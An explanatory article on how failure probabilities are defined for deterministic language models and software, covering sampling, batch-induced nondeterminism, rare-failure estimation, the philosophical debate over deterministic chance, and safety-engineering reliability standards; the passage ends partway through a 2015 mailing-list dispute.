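# Failure probabilities of deterministic AI systems, and the search for rare failures in language models

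## Deterministic models and the failure criterion

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A pocket calculator is deterministic, and a trained neural network is too, in principle, because its output is computed by arithmetic from the input and the weights, the numbers set during training. People who build and test AI systems still speak of the probability that a system will fail, and they want that probability to be extremely small for the worst failures. The topic matters most for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, because the public sends them so many different inputs that a failure no tester saw can still occur in use.

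A deterministic system either fails on a given input or doesn't. A failure probability between 0 and 1 therefore has to come from something that varies, and the usual choice is the input.

### The failure rate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the definition with four symbols. The model is a function $M$, which takes an input $x$ to an output $M(x)$. The input distribution $D$ gives each possible input its probability of reaching the model. The failure criterion $C$ is a rule that labels every output 1 (a failure) or 0 (not a failure). The failure rate is then

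$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,].$$

The failure probability is the probability that the criterion assigns the label 1 when the model runs on an input $x$ drawn from $D$. The draw of $x$ is the only random step. For a finite list of inputs, the formula reduces to the sum of $D(x)$ over every $x$ on which the model fails.

Wu and Hilton used an unambiguous criterion, whether the model's next word-piece is a particular one picked in advance. Criteria for real harm are less clear-cut. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models under 20 sampling settings and had another language model, the judge, sort each response into refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A failure criterion has only two labels, so partial compliance must count as either a failure or a refusal, and the choice affects the results. The label varied across the settings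 for 17.8% of requests when partial compliance counted as a failure, and for 11.4% when it counted as a refusal.

The judge was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five byte-identical responses to each of 154 requests, but for nine of these requests the judge did not give all five responses the same label, probably in part because Larsen had left the judge's random sampling on. The formula above assumes that a given output always gets the same label. That assumption fails with a noisy judge, so some of the apparent variation in the model is actually variation in $C$.

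### Greedy decoding, temperature and seeds

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The computation before the pick is deterministic, so whether the whole system is deterministic depends on how the software picks the token.

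Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Temperature sampling draws the token at random, after a number $T$, the temperature, has sharpened or flattened the probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability of selection is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at $T = 1$. These become about 78%, 20% and 2% at $T = 0.5$, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero".

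Computers make these random draws with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so a sampled model with a known seed is deterministic, at least in principle. This suggests treating both kinds of model the same way, by counting the random bits $r$ as part of the input. The full input $(x, r)$ then determines the output $M(x, r)$. In answer to a question during his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton said that he normally thinks of the model as deterministic, but that one can equally "imagine some random bits on the side of D" (Hilton, 2025).

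The query risk of a prompt $x$ is the probability of failure when $x$ is fixed and only $r$ varies. The failure rate is the probability of failure when both vary, so it equals the average of the query risks, weighted by $D$. If the model fails on a prompt for 2% of seeds, that prompt has a query risk of 0.02, even though the outcome for each pair of prompt and seed is deterministic. Greedy decoding might never fail on that prompt, since the harmful continuation need not be the most probable one.

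The random bits can also go into the prompt as text. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of language models that grade other models' work, used greedy decoding throughout but appended a new string of 64 random characters to the instructions on each trial, with a note telling the model to ignore it. The researchers estimated that the strings produced about as much variation as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Because each trial used a different input, they measured a rate over strings, and any change in verdict came from characters that carry no meaning.

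Testers can't always turn sampling off. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus ignores. A tester can't set or see $r$ for such a model, and can only repeat the query and count the failures.

### Why temperature zero still varies

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a simple test of greedy decoding. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

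The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model computes many long sums. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to save time, and, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the routines on the graphics processor split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The last digits of the logits for one user's prompt can therefore change with the number of other requests in the batch.

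The shift is nearly always harmless, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case where one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and every later token is then based on different preceding text.

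Yuan and colleagues blamed the changing order of addition on the scheduling of parallel threads inside the processor. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation, arguing that the routines in a model's normal forward computation don't depend on which thread finishes first, and that a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same outputs. Its second experiment strongly supports this view. The researchers rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, left the parallel hardware in place, and got 1,000 identical completions. The rewritten routines were slower, and a benchmark job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 even after some tuning. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same account and adds that setting a seed doesn't fix the problem, since a seed controls the random draws but not the rounding.

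Yuan and colleagues found that the effect can be large, whatever its cause. They ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The accuracy did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic.

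Later work has shown more exactly where batching changes a model's output. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared batched runs of five models with a deterministic reference and found that batching changed the chosen token at between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps, mostly where the top two tokens nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, saw 62 changes in 32,640 steps of a very small model, all among the 4.3% of steps with the narrowest gap between the top two logits. Rerunning the same text alone changed nothing. The effect of batching also varied with text length. With texts of 384 tokens, batching disturbed more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16, but with texts of 512 tokens it had no effect at any batch size they tried, so a tester who happened to use the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batching doesn't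 affect the output.

Larsen's data suggest that numerical effects can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. At temperature 0, the judge's label changed across five repeats for 5% to 12% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The temperature 0 figures also include the judge's own inconsistency, which Larsen could not fully separate from the numerical effects. For Qwen 2.5, at least nine of the 81 changes came from the judge alone.

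For defining a failure rate, the batch is another input that the user can't see, like the random bits. From here on, a deterministic model is one with a single possible output for each complete input, where a complete input includes everything that affects the output.

### One million prompts, fifty failures

Suppose a deterministic model accepts exactly one million possible prompts, and its output meets the failure criterion on 50 of them. For any given prompt, the probability of failure is 1 if it is one of those 50 and 0 otherwise. When prompts are drawn uniformly at random, the failure rate is 50 in 1,000,000, or 5 in 100,000.

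The failure probability of 5 in 100,000 in the example applies to the model together with a set of alternatives, meaning the cases and weights used to calculate it, and not to any single prompt. Different weights on the same million prompts would give a different number. This raises the question of whether the figure describes the model, the user's habits or only the tester's ignorance of which prompts are bad. (Philosophers have a similar dispute over whether a determined outcome can have an objective chance other than 0 or 1.) Even if everyone agreed on what the figure means, there would still be the practical question of how a tester who doesn't have the list of 50 bad prompts can measure a rate that low.

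### Naive sampling

The obvious way to estimate the failure probability is to draw $n$ inputs independently from $D$, run the model on each, and divide the number of failures by $n$. This method is called naive sampling in this literature and plain Monte Carlo in statistics. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, its estimate is correct on average for any model, and it is hard to improve on when failures are common.

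When failures are rare, estimating their probability by the fraction of sampled trials that fail usually gives zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent trials contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 trials, this is about 99.0% if the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and 99.9999% if it is 1 in a billion. A tester who initially thought these two rates equally likely should, after 1,000 trials without a failure, raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to about 50.25%. The result does count against high rates, since any rate above about 3 in 1,000 would have produced at least one failure with at least 95% probability. Wu and Hilton state the general rule that once the probability falls well below $1/n$, the estimate is nearly always 0, whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

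More trials improve the estimate, but slowly. In the example of the million prompts, 1,000 random draws contain no failures about 95% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing even one failure takes about 60,000 draws, and an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about two million. Running every prompt once would take half as many runs and give the exact answer, but real language models have too many possible inputs for that. The small research models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about $7 \times 10^{46}$ different inputs of ten tokens.

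A service that answers ten million queries a day would fail about 100 times a day at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and about once every hundred days at 1 in a billion. Both estimates are accurate only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Hilton says his main reason for studying failures too rare to find in a billion runs is distribution shift, in which the inputs in use stop resembling those in the test. An input that almost never comes up in testing can become common when circumstances change or when someone looks for it.

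## Can a determined outcome have a probability other than 0 or 1?

A failure rate over a million prompts doesn't settle whether a single run on one prompt has its own failure probability. Philosophers have long argued about this question for coins, dice and gases, because classical physics treats their behaviour as fixed in advance, and software engineers have argued about it for ordinary programs.

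The rate is well defined and obeys the mathematical rules of probability whichever side is right. But obeying those rules isn't enough to make a number a probability. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, points out that the areas of regions on a table top obey them too, and areas aren't probabilities. Philosophers disagree about what else a number needs to count as the objective probability of a single event, and about whether any number except 0 or 1 can qualify when the event is already determined.

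### Chance, credence and frequency

Chance is a probability in the world. If a coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads on its next toss, it has that chance whether or not anyone knows it, and people can be wrong about it. Credence is a person's degree of belief, which depends on what the person knows. Relative frequency is the proportion of trials that had a given outcome, such as the number of heads divided by the number of tosses.

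Credence, chance and frequency often have different values. Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing on one side, but you don't know which. Your credence in heads should be 1/2, although the chance is either 0.6 or 0.4. If you toss the coin once, the frequency of heads will be 0 or 1. Frequencies are good evidence about chances, but a fair coin can produce almost any frequency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* notes, even a million heads in a row has a chance slightly above zero.

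A credence between 0 and 1 can be sensible even when the outcome is long past. In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) describe people who have watched half of a football match recorded years ago and, because they don't know the result, are 2/3 confident that their team will win.

The philosophers Karl Popper and David Lewis thought that probabilities in a deterministic world can only describe someone's ignorance. Lewis wrote that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done". Loewer gives the argument they probably had in mind. Someone who knew the laws and the exact initial state of a deterministic universe could work out everything else, so a probability seems to have nothing to describe except ignorance. This view is called incompatibilism. Compatibilists hold that a determined event can still have a chance between 0 and 1.

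### Schaffer's argument

*Deterministic Chance?* (Schaffer 2007) gives the most detailed case for incompatibilism. Many functions obey the rules of probability, so Schaffer identifies chance by its connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation. He argues that in a deterministic world, only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 can have these connections.

The connection to credence is Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that a person who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else of relevance, should be exactly that confident in it. In symbols,

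$$C(p \mid \mathrm{Ch}(p) = x \text{ and } E) = x.$$

Here $C$ is the credence function of a reasonable person, $p$ is a claim about the outcome, $\mathrm{Ch}(p)$ is its chance, and $E$ is the person's other evidence. $E$ must be admissible, which means that it may affect the person's confidence in $p$ only by affecting their opinion about the chance of $p$. Records of how the coin landed last year are admissible. A reliable report from the future of how it will land tomorrow is not. Lewis counted the whole history of the world up to the present, $H$, as admissible, and the laws of nature, $L$, as well. He also thought that $H$ and $L$ together entail what the chances are, which gives a shorter version of the principle:

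$$C(p \mid H \text{ and } L) = \mathrm{Ch}(p).$$

*Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) sets out Schaffer's argument from here to incompatibilism. The steps below apply it to a coin that is about to land heads in a deterministic world.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the chance of heads is 1/2.
2. Because the world is deterministic, $H$ and $L$ entail that the coin will land heads. A reasonable person who knew both would have a credence of 1 in heads.
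3. By the shorter version of the Principal Principle, that credence equals the chance of heads.
4. The chance of heads is therefore 1, which contradicts the supposition.

If the coin is about to land tails, the same steps give heads a chance of 0.

The connection between chance and possibility leads to the same result without mentioning anyone's beliefs. If an outcome has some chance of happening, it must be possible in the circumstances. Schaffer interprets this to mean that the outcome happens in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to now. In a deterministic world, the laws and the past allow only one future. If the coin will land tails, it lands tails in every possible world that shares those laws and that history, so heads has a chance of 0 and tails has a chance of 1. If it will land heads, the chances are reversed.

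Chance is connected to the laws of nature by the requirement that those laws and the history up to now entail what the chances are. Schaffer claims that the laws of a deterministic world don't supply any chances between 0 and 1.

The remaining connections matter less to the argument. The connection to time requires that only future events be chancy. *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* (Eagle, 2019) retells Lewis's example of a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00. The chance of reaching the centre by noon rises and falls with each turn, and becomes 1 when the person gets there at 11:49. Intrinsicness requires that exact duplicates of a trial have the same chances, and causation requires that a chance which explains how a cause led to its effect concern an event between the two. According to Glynn, Schaffer saw no conflict between these three connections and intermediate chances. List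 and Pivato think that the connection to time also rules out intermediate chances in a deterministic world, since the past has already settled every event.

### Probabilities over initial conditions

Loewer had already given a reason to doubt the lawhood premise, using the example of an ice cube in warm water. Classical statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, treats the water and ice as particles that follow deterministic laws. Under those laws, some arrangements of the particles would lead the ice cube to grow and the water to get warmer. Physicists explain why this never happens by saying that such arrangements are extremely improbable. If that probability were only a credence, the explanation would be odd, because our ignorance of where the particles are can't make ice melt.

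The standard alternative interpretations of probability don't help much. There is only one universe, so it makes no sense to ask how often different initial conditions occur. Some philosophers think of chance as a propensity, a tendency of one state to produce another, but under deterministic laws each state produces the next with a probability of 1.

Loewer's solution uses Lewis's own theory of laws, the best-system account. On this account, the laws are the generalizations in whichever summary of the world's events best balances simplicity and informativeness. For a long record of coin flips, a complete list of the results is informative but very complicated. The statement that the flips are independent, each with a probability of 1/2 of heads, is far simpler and fits the record about as well as any simple statement could. Lewis allowed statements like this into the summary and took the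 chances to be the probabilities in those statements.

Loewer applies the idea to the whole universe. His candidate for the best summary, taken from the philosopher David Albert, has three parts: the deterministic laws of motion, the statement that the universe began in a special low-entropy (highly ordered) state, and a uniform probability distribution over the exact arrangements of particles compatible with that beginning. Together they yield the familiar regularities about melting ice and spreading gases. The distribution is then a law too, and it can't conflict with the laws of motion because it covers only the starting conditions. Loewer suggests that Lewis missed this option because he assumed that every law about chance must give the chance of what comes next based on the history so far.

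Schaffer replies with a rival summary, which consists of the laws of motion plus the exact initial state of the universe. In a deterministic world this entails every event, so the probability distribution would seem to add nothing. Glynn disagrees, because Lewis also wanted the laws to cover general kinds of situation. The rival summary entails what happens to each actual ice cube, but it does not entail what happens in general, or how probably, when ice is put in warm water. Glynn also notes that nobody has settled how complicated an exact initial state is, since it might count as one extra statement or as infinitely many.

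Loewer's account works only if laws and chances are summaries of events. People who think that laws govern events rather than summarize them can't easily accept a probability distribution over a beginning that happened once. The account also doesn't refute the possibility premise, because even if the distribution is a law, the full past of a coin that will land tails still rules out heads.

Jenann Ismael makes a more general argument for including a distribution. Deterministic laws yield an exact future from an exact initial state, but no scientist ever knows the exact state. To predict anything from a measurement, a scientist has to weigh the many states that the measurement allows. In a 2009 paper quoted by Eagle, Ismael calls a probability measure over the physically possible trajectories "an indispensable component of any theory" that makes predictions or can gain support from evidence.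 If that is right, deterministic laws never make testable predictions on their own. But an incompatibilist can agree that scientists need the measure and say they need it because they don't know the exact state, so Ismael's point doesn't by itself show that the probabilities are chances.

### Chance at different levels

Glynn answers the credence, possibility and lawhood premises with a single change to the idea of chance, arguing that an event's chance depends on a level of description as well as on the time. The dependence on time already allows an event to have a chance of 0.3 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday without contradiction.

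His main example is a cross between two pea plants called Jim and Jill. Each carries one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow peas and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant. By Mendel's laws, their offspring, Tom, has a probability of 3/4 of having round peas and 1/4 of having green ones, so the chance of round green peas is 3/16, or 0.1875. Suppose that the physics underneath is deterministic. The physical laws, together with the exact state of every particle, then give round green peas a chance of 0 or 1. For Glynn both values are correct, at different levels:

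$$\mathrm{Ch}_{\text{genetic}}(p) = 0.1875, \qquad \mathrm{Ch}_{\text{physical}}(p) = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

Mendel's laws don't depend on whether physics is deterministic. They support predictions and explanations, they imply what would have happened if someone had crossed two other plants, and experiments confirm them. Glynn concludes that they are real laws and that Schaffer's lawhood premise does not account for them.

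Glynn answers the credence premise by arguing that $H$ and $L$ together are not admissible evidence when the chance in question is the genetic one. They include the position of every particle, which reveals the colour of Tom's peas directly rather than through the genetic chance. The shorter version of the Principal Principle is therefore invalid, and the contradiction in step 4 disappears. Glynn concedes that someone who knew the whole history and all the laws should probably ignore 0.1875 and be certain one way or the other. An incompatibilist can reply that a number people should drop as soon as they learn more looks a lot like a credence.

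For an outcome to have a chance above 0, Glynn requires only that it be compatible with the past and with the laws at the same level as the chance. In his supporting thought experiment, physics makes it almost certain that Tom will have round green peas, and only an extremely unlikely quantum event could prevent it. Mendel's laws give any other result a chance of 0.8125. Schaffer's principle allows this chance as long as the quantum event is possible, but the chance would have to fall to 0 if the physics became fully deterministic, even though nothing about breeding peas had changed. It seems absurd for the genetic chance to depend on something so remote. An incompatibilist could avoid the absurdity by denying that 0.8125 was ever a chance.

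Glynn also uses the connection between chance and causation against Schaffer, who he thinks states it wrongly. According to Glynn, the platitude most people accept is that causes usually raise the chances of their effects. For a cause $c$ and an effect $e$, this means that just before $c$ happens, $\mathrm{Ch}(e \mid c)$ is greater than $\mathrm{Ch}(e \mid \text{not } c)$. If all chances are 0 or 1, a cause that happens already had a chance of 1, so "not $c$" had a chance of 0, and $\mathrm{Ch}(e \mid \text{not } c)$ is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero. No cause in a deterministic world could then raise the chance of anything. This is a problem only for people who think causation involves chance in this way, and Glynn admits that his version of the connection is contentious.

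### Coarse histories that branch

The standard incompatibilist answer to the argument from levels is that higher-level probabilities are epistemic, meaning that they reflect limited information. According to Eagle, Schaffer regards probabilities like Mendel's as "objectively informed" but still epistemic. List and Pivato think that earlier compatibilists, including Glynn, never fully answered this objection, and they try to answer it with a formal model.

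In List and Pivato's model, a system has a state at each moment, and its history is the sequence of those states. A system is deterministic if every history up to a given time has exactly one possible continuation. Coarse-graining groups many detailed states into one broader state, as the word "liquid" covers many arrangements of water molecules. They show that a system can be deterministic in its detailed states even when a history of its broader states has more than one possible continuation.

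Their simplest example is a system whose state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1. At each step the number changes according to the rule

$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 2s & \text{if } s \le 1/2, \\ 2 - 2s & \text{if } s > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

In the coarse description, a number is labeled A if it is at most 1/2 and B if it is larger. A system that starts at 0.30 goes to 0.60 and then 0.80, so its coarse history is A, B, B. A system that starts at 0.40 goes to 0.80 and then back to 0.40, so its coarse history is A, B, A. Each number has exactly one successor, but someone who knows only that the coarse history began A, B can't tell which letter comes next.

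Every sequence of As and Bs is possible in this system, and the starting numbers that produce a given sequence of $t$ letters fill an interval of length $1/2^t$. If intervals of equal length get equal probability, the letters behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin. Dividing the numbers into more groups, each with its own letter, doesn't remove the branching as long as the number of groups is finite, because the rule typically doubles the distance between two nearby numbers at every step.

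List and Pivato argue that Schaffer's reasoning mixes levels when it combines a coarse outcome, such as heads, with a detailed history of particles. If we describe the outcome coarsely, we must describe the past coarsely too, and then even the complete past can leave both outcomes open. They also say that a probability is only a credence, due to missing information alone, if it becomes 0 or 1 once we add the complete history at the chosen level. Before a gambler throws two dice, the chance of a pair of ones is 1/36. After the dice have landed behind a screen, the gambler may still be 1/36 confident, but this is only a credence, because the complete history at the everyday level includes how the dice landed. If the dice are deterministic, Schaffer would have to treat both probabilities as credences, whereas List and Pivato preserve the distinction that most people make between them.

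List and Pivato argue more for the existence of these chances than for particular values. Branching shows that several futures are open at a level, but not how probable each one is. They acknowledge that the sequences of As and Bs allow many chance functions besides the one with equal probabilities, which they prefer because it treats the two letters alike. They also accept that people might use coarse descriptions only because of their own limitations, but hold that the chances would still be objective relative to the level. An incompatibilist can reasonably ask why chance relative to a level should be the kind that matters.

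Eagle thinks this part of the debate is deadlocked. Compatibilists start with the probabilities in successful sciences and infer that the outcomes must be possible in some sense. Incompatibilists start with what the laws and the past allow and infer that the scientific probabilities aren't chances. Each side can find a meaning of "possible" that makes its inference work.

### What a coin can do

In *Deterministic Chance*, Eagle (2011) agrees with Schaffer that the compatibilist accounts published by then, including those of Loewer, Glynn and Ismael, each miss some central truth about chance. But he thinks Schaffer is wrong to turn everyday truths about chance into formal principles that make incompatibilism almost inevitable.

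Eagle proposes starting from another truth, that an outcome has a chance above zero exactly when it can happen. His reason is that it sounds contradictory to say that a coin can't land heads but has some chance of landing heads. He adds that what "can" happen depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. In an example of Lewis's, an English speaker can speak Finnish given the shape of his larynx, but can't given his schooling. Both statements are objectively true. In the same way, a coin that is determined to land tails can land heads given its shape and how people toss coins, but can't given the exact position and speed of everything around it.

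This explains why each side finds its own position obvious. Gamblers hold few facts fixed, while philosophers who mention the entire past hold all of them fixed. The proposal only separates zero chances from nonzero ones, as Eagle says, so it can't explain why the chance of heads is 1/2 rather than 1/10.

Eagle (2019) gives a new argument for incompatibilism that doesn't use the word "possible". If an outcome is already settled not to happen, it has no chance of happening. Determined outcomes seem to be settled in advance, so none of them could have a chance between 0 and 1. Eagle thinks that compatibilists can resist the argument by questioning what "settled" means, though this may require a bigger concession than resisting the older arguments does. McCoy also defends incompatibilism in *No Chances in a Deterministic World* (2019), arguing that the probabilities in statistical mechanics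 pose no special problem of interpretation.

### Lyon's and Gallow's alternatives

Aidan Lyon argues that a probability can be something other than a chance or a credence, although both sides often assume it must be one or the other. As List and Pivato summarize his view, the probabilities in statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory are counterfactual probabilities, which mainly convey information about what would have happened if things had been different. A high probability that an ice cube melts would mean, roughly, that it would also have melted in nearly all slightly different arrangements of its molecules. This can be true even if the actual ice cube had no chance of doing anything else, and even if nobody has any beliefs about it. Lyon can therefore accept Schaffer's conclusion about chance without reducing the physicist's probability to ignorance, but he still needs a way to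 weigh the nearby possibilities against one another.

Dmitri Gallow tries to build chance out of credence. He uses the method of arbitrary functions, which shows how a deterministic process can turn many different starting probabilities into nearly the same final one. Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, takes the method's name from the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

Suppose that a tossed coin starts heads up, never bounces, and lands heads if it makes an even number of half-turns. As the spin gets faster, the outcome alternates between heads and tails, with each narrow band of speeds giving one result. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over 11 equal bands, with heads at both ends, is 6/11 or about 55% confident of heads. With 101 bands, the figure is 51/101, or about 50.5%. An uneven spread also gives a figure close to 1/2 if it covers many bands and changes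 little from one band to the next. People who disagree about how fast the coin will spin can therefore still agree that the probability of heads is about 1/2.

Gallow takes the method's starting probabilities from the credences that a reasonable person could have before seeing any evidence. He argues that the resulting chances satisfy a version of the Principal Principle and can explain long-run frequencies. Myrvold takes a similar approach and calls the result "epistemic chance". Loewer's complaint about ice and ignorance is less damaging here than it is to pure credence, because the physics of the coin largely determines the chances and the reasonable person's exact opinions hardly matter. But opinions are still part of the definition, so people who think chance is fully independent of minds will probably object.

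### A coin toss and a fixed prompt

Everyone in this debate can accept 1/2 as a sensible credence for heads in an ordinary coin toss. They disagree about the chance of heads when a fast camera measures the coin in mid-air and a computer correctly predicts tails. Schaffer would say the chance was 0 all along and the camera only changed what people know. Glynn would say a chance of 1/2 can still exist at the everyday level, but people who see the prediction should ignore that chance. List and Pivato would ask whether the camera's readings belong to the chosen level of description. If they do, the coarse history may no longer branch, in which case the chance at that level is 0.

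A language model that uses greedy decoding on one fixed prompt is a harder case for compatibilists than a coin toss. The everyday description of a coin toss leaves the result open, but the everyday description of the model, which consists of its weights, the exact prompt and the decoding rule, is supposed to fix the output. Engineers design computers so that tiny physical differences don't affect the arithmetic. Glynn would find only deterministic rules at the level of the program. On List and Pivato's test, a tester's 1% confidence that the model will fail is only a credence, since it becomes 0 or 1 once the full digital state is given. Even Loewer's distribution over particles would give each output a probability very near 0 or 1, with the small difference due to possible hardware faults.

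A model on a shared server is more like a coin, because its answer can depend on the other requests the server is handling. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, those requests led 8 of 1,000 greedy runs to word Feynman's birthplace differently. If we describe the situation by the prompt and leave out the other requests, more than one answer is possible, and a compatibilist could take 8 in 1,000 as evidence of a chance of about 0.8%. Schaffer would reply that the other requests had already settled each answer. With arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size, a greedy run can give only one answer to each prompt.

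Compatibilists can also make the description of the prompt coarser. The description "a user asks where Feynman was born" covers many wordings, and the model might answer some correctly and others wrongly. Glynn would want a law at this level. A company's records of past errors are only frequencies, and they would resemble Mendel's laws only if they supported reliable predictions about new users. List and Pivato's argument would allow a chance here, but the branching doesn't determine its value. The value depends on how much weight each wording gets, and so on an input distribution, which raises the separate problem of which alternatives to count.

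Lyon's view fits the single prompt more naturally. A tester can say that the model answered this prompt correctly but would have failed on 3% of close paraphrases chosen by a stated method. This describes how fragile the correct answer was without implying that the actual run could have gone differently. Gallow's method is less promising for prompts than for coins, because it gives a stable number only when successes and failures alternate finely and evenly across the possible inputs. If failures cluster around one unusual topic, two reasonable people with different expectations about the users can reach very different failure probabilities.

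On every view, a person can have a credence, or degree of confidence, between 0 and 1 in a determined outcome. Suppose someone draws one of the million prompts at random and hides it from the tester. Before the run, the tester's credence that the model will fail should be 5 in 100,000, even though the outcome is already determined. After the run, the tester knows whether the model failed.

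## How software engineering defines failure probability

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether a deterministic program can have a failure probability. One side holds that software failures are systematic, meaning that a program that fails on an input fails on it every time until someone corrects the fault, so there seems to be nothing for a probability to measure. This argument resembles Schaffer's case against chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world. The engineers also had to make a practical decision, because safety standards must specify what evidence a manufacturer must supply before its software can control a reactor or an aircraft.

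### Systematic and random failures

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* quotes the standard's definition of a random hardware failure, which occurs at a random time and results from some form of physical degradation. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", according to the entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the standard's publisher. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Replacing a worn-out relay with a new one of the same design fixes a random failure, but a new copy of a faulty program has the same fault.

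A note in the standard, reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, adds that engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures reasonably well, but not those of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. This is a weaker claim than the objection, since a rate can exist even if it is hard to measure. Annex D of the same standard has tables showing how much failure-free operation a program needs before an engineer can claim a given failure rate for it. By contrast, the aviation software standard DO-178C states that the available methods for predicting software reliability did not give results that deserved confidence (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

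Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that the word "systematic" has misled people. It describes the fault mechanism, the deterministic way a fault turns certain inputs into failures. Users and regulators care about the failure process, the series of failures that occurs once the program is in use. Nobody can predict when the next triggering input will arrive, so Littlewood concludes that probability is as necessary for describing software failures as it is for describing the failures of worn-out relays.

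A weather station's program might crash every time the temperature reads exactly −40 degrees, but the date of the next such reading is uncertain. The program would also crash more often in Siberia than in Sicily. This is why Littlewood says that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment, not of the program alone.

Littlewood adds that many software failures are hard to reproduce in practice because they depend on conditions such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. Similarly, a language model's greedy output can vary with the other requests on its server.

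### Operational profile and probability of failure on demand

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a program receives in a particular use. In the earlier notation, it is the input distribution $D$ in real operation rather than in testing.

Some safety systems act only when something else goes wrong. For example, a reactor's protection system must shut the plant down if it enters a dangerous state. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. The probability of failure on demand is the probability that the system fails on a demand drawn from the operational profile, so it is a failure rate in the sense already defined. For systems that work continuously, such as flight controls, engineers usually give failures per hour instead.

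A demand can be much longer than a single input. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) counts a whole aircraft mission as one demand on the aircraft's software. The choice of unit can greatly change the failure probability. If an AI agent takes 100 steps to complete a task, and each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 probability of failure, about 1 task in 100 will contain a failure.

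A failure probability estimated for one use of a program also can't be applied to another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability under one operational profile from tests under another.

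### The 2015 mailing-list dispute

In 2015 Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, and Littlewood wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a paper meant to replace Annex D with clearer guidance. They complained that many developers put their hours of operation into the tables without checking that the mathematics applied. They thought the paper was uncontroversial, but it started a long argument on the System Safety mailing list.

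Martyn Thomas, one of the participants, described a company that gives a program to test users, corrects some of the errors they report, and finds that the program runs longer and longer between failures. He asked what to call the property that was increasing, if not reliability. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), the consultant Nick Tudor answered with the example of a program that has one undetected error. He asked which reliability figure to pick, given that the program would seem 100% reliable if the test users never triggered the error, but a later customer whose use always triggered it would find the program 0% reliable.

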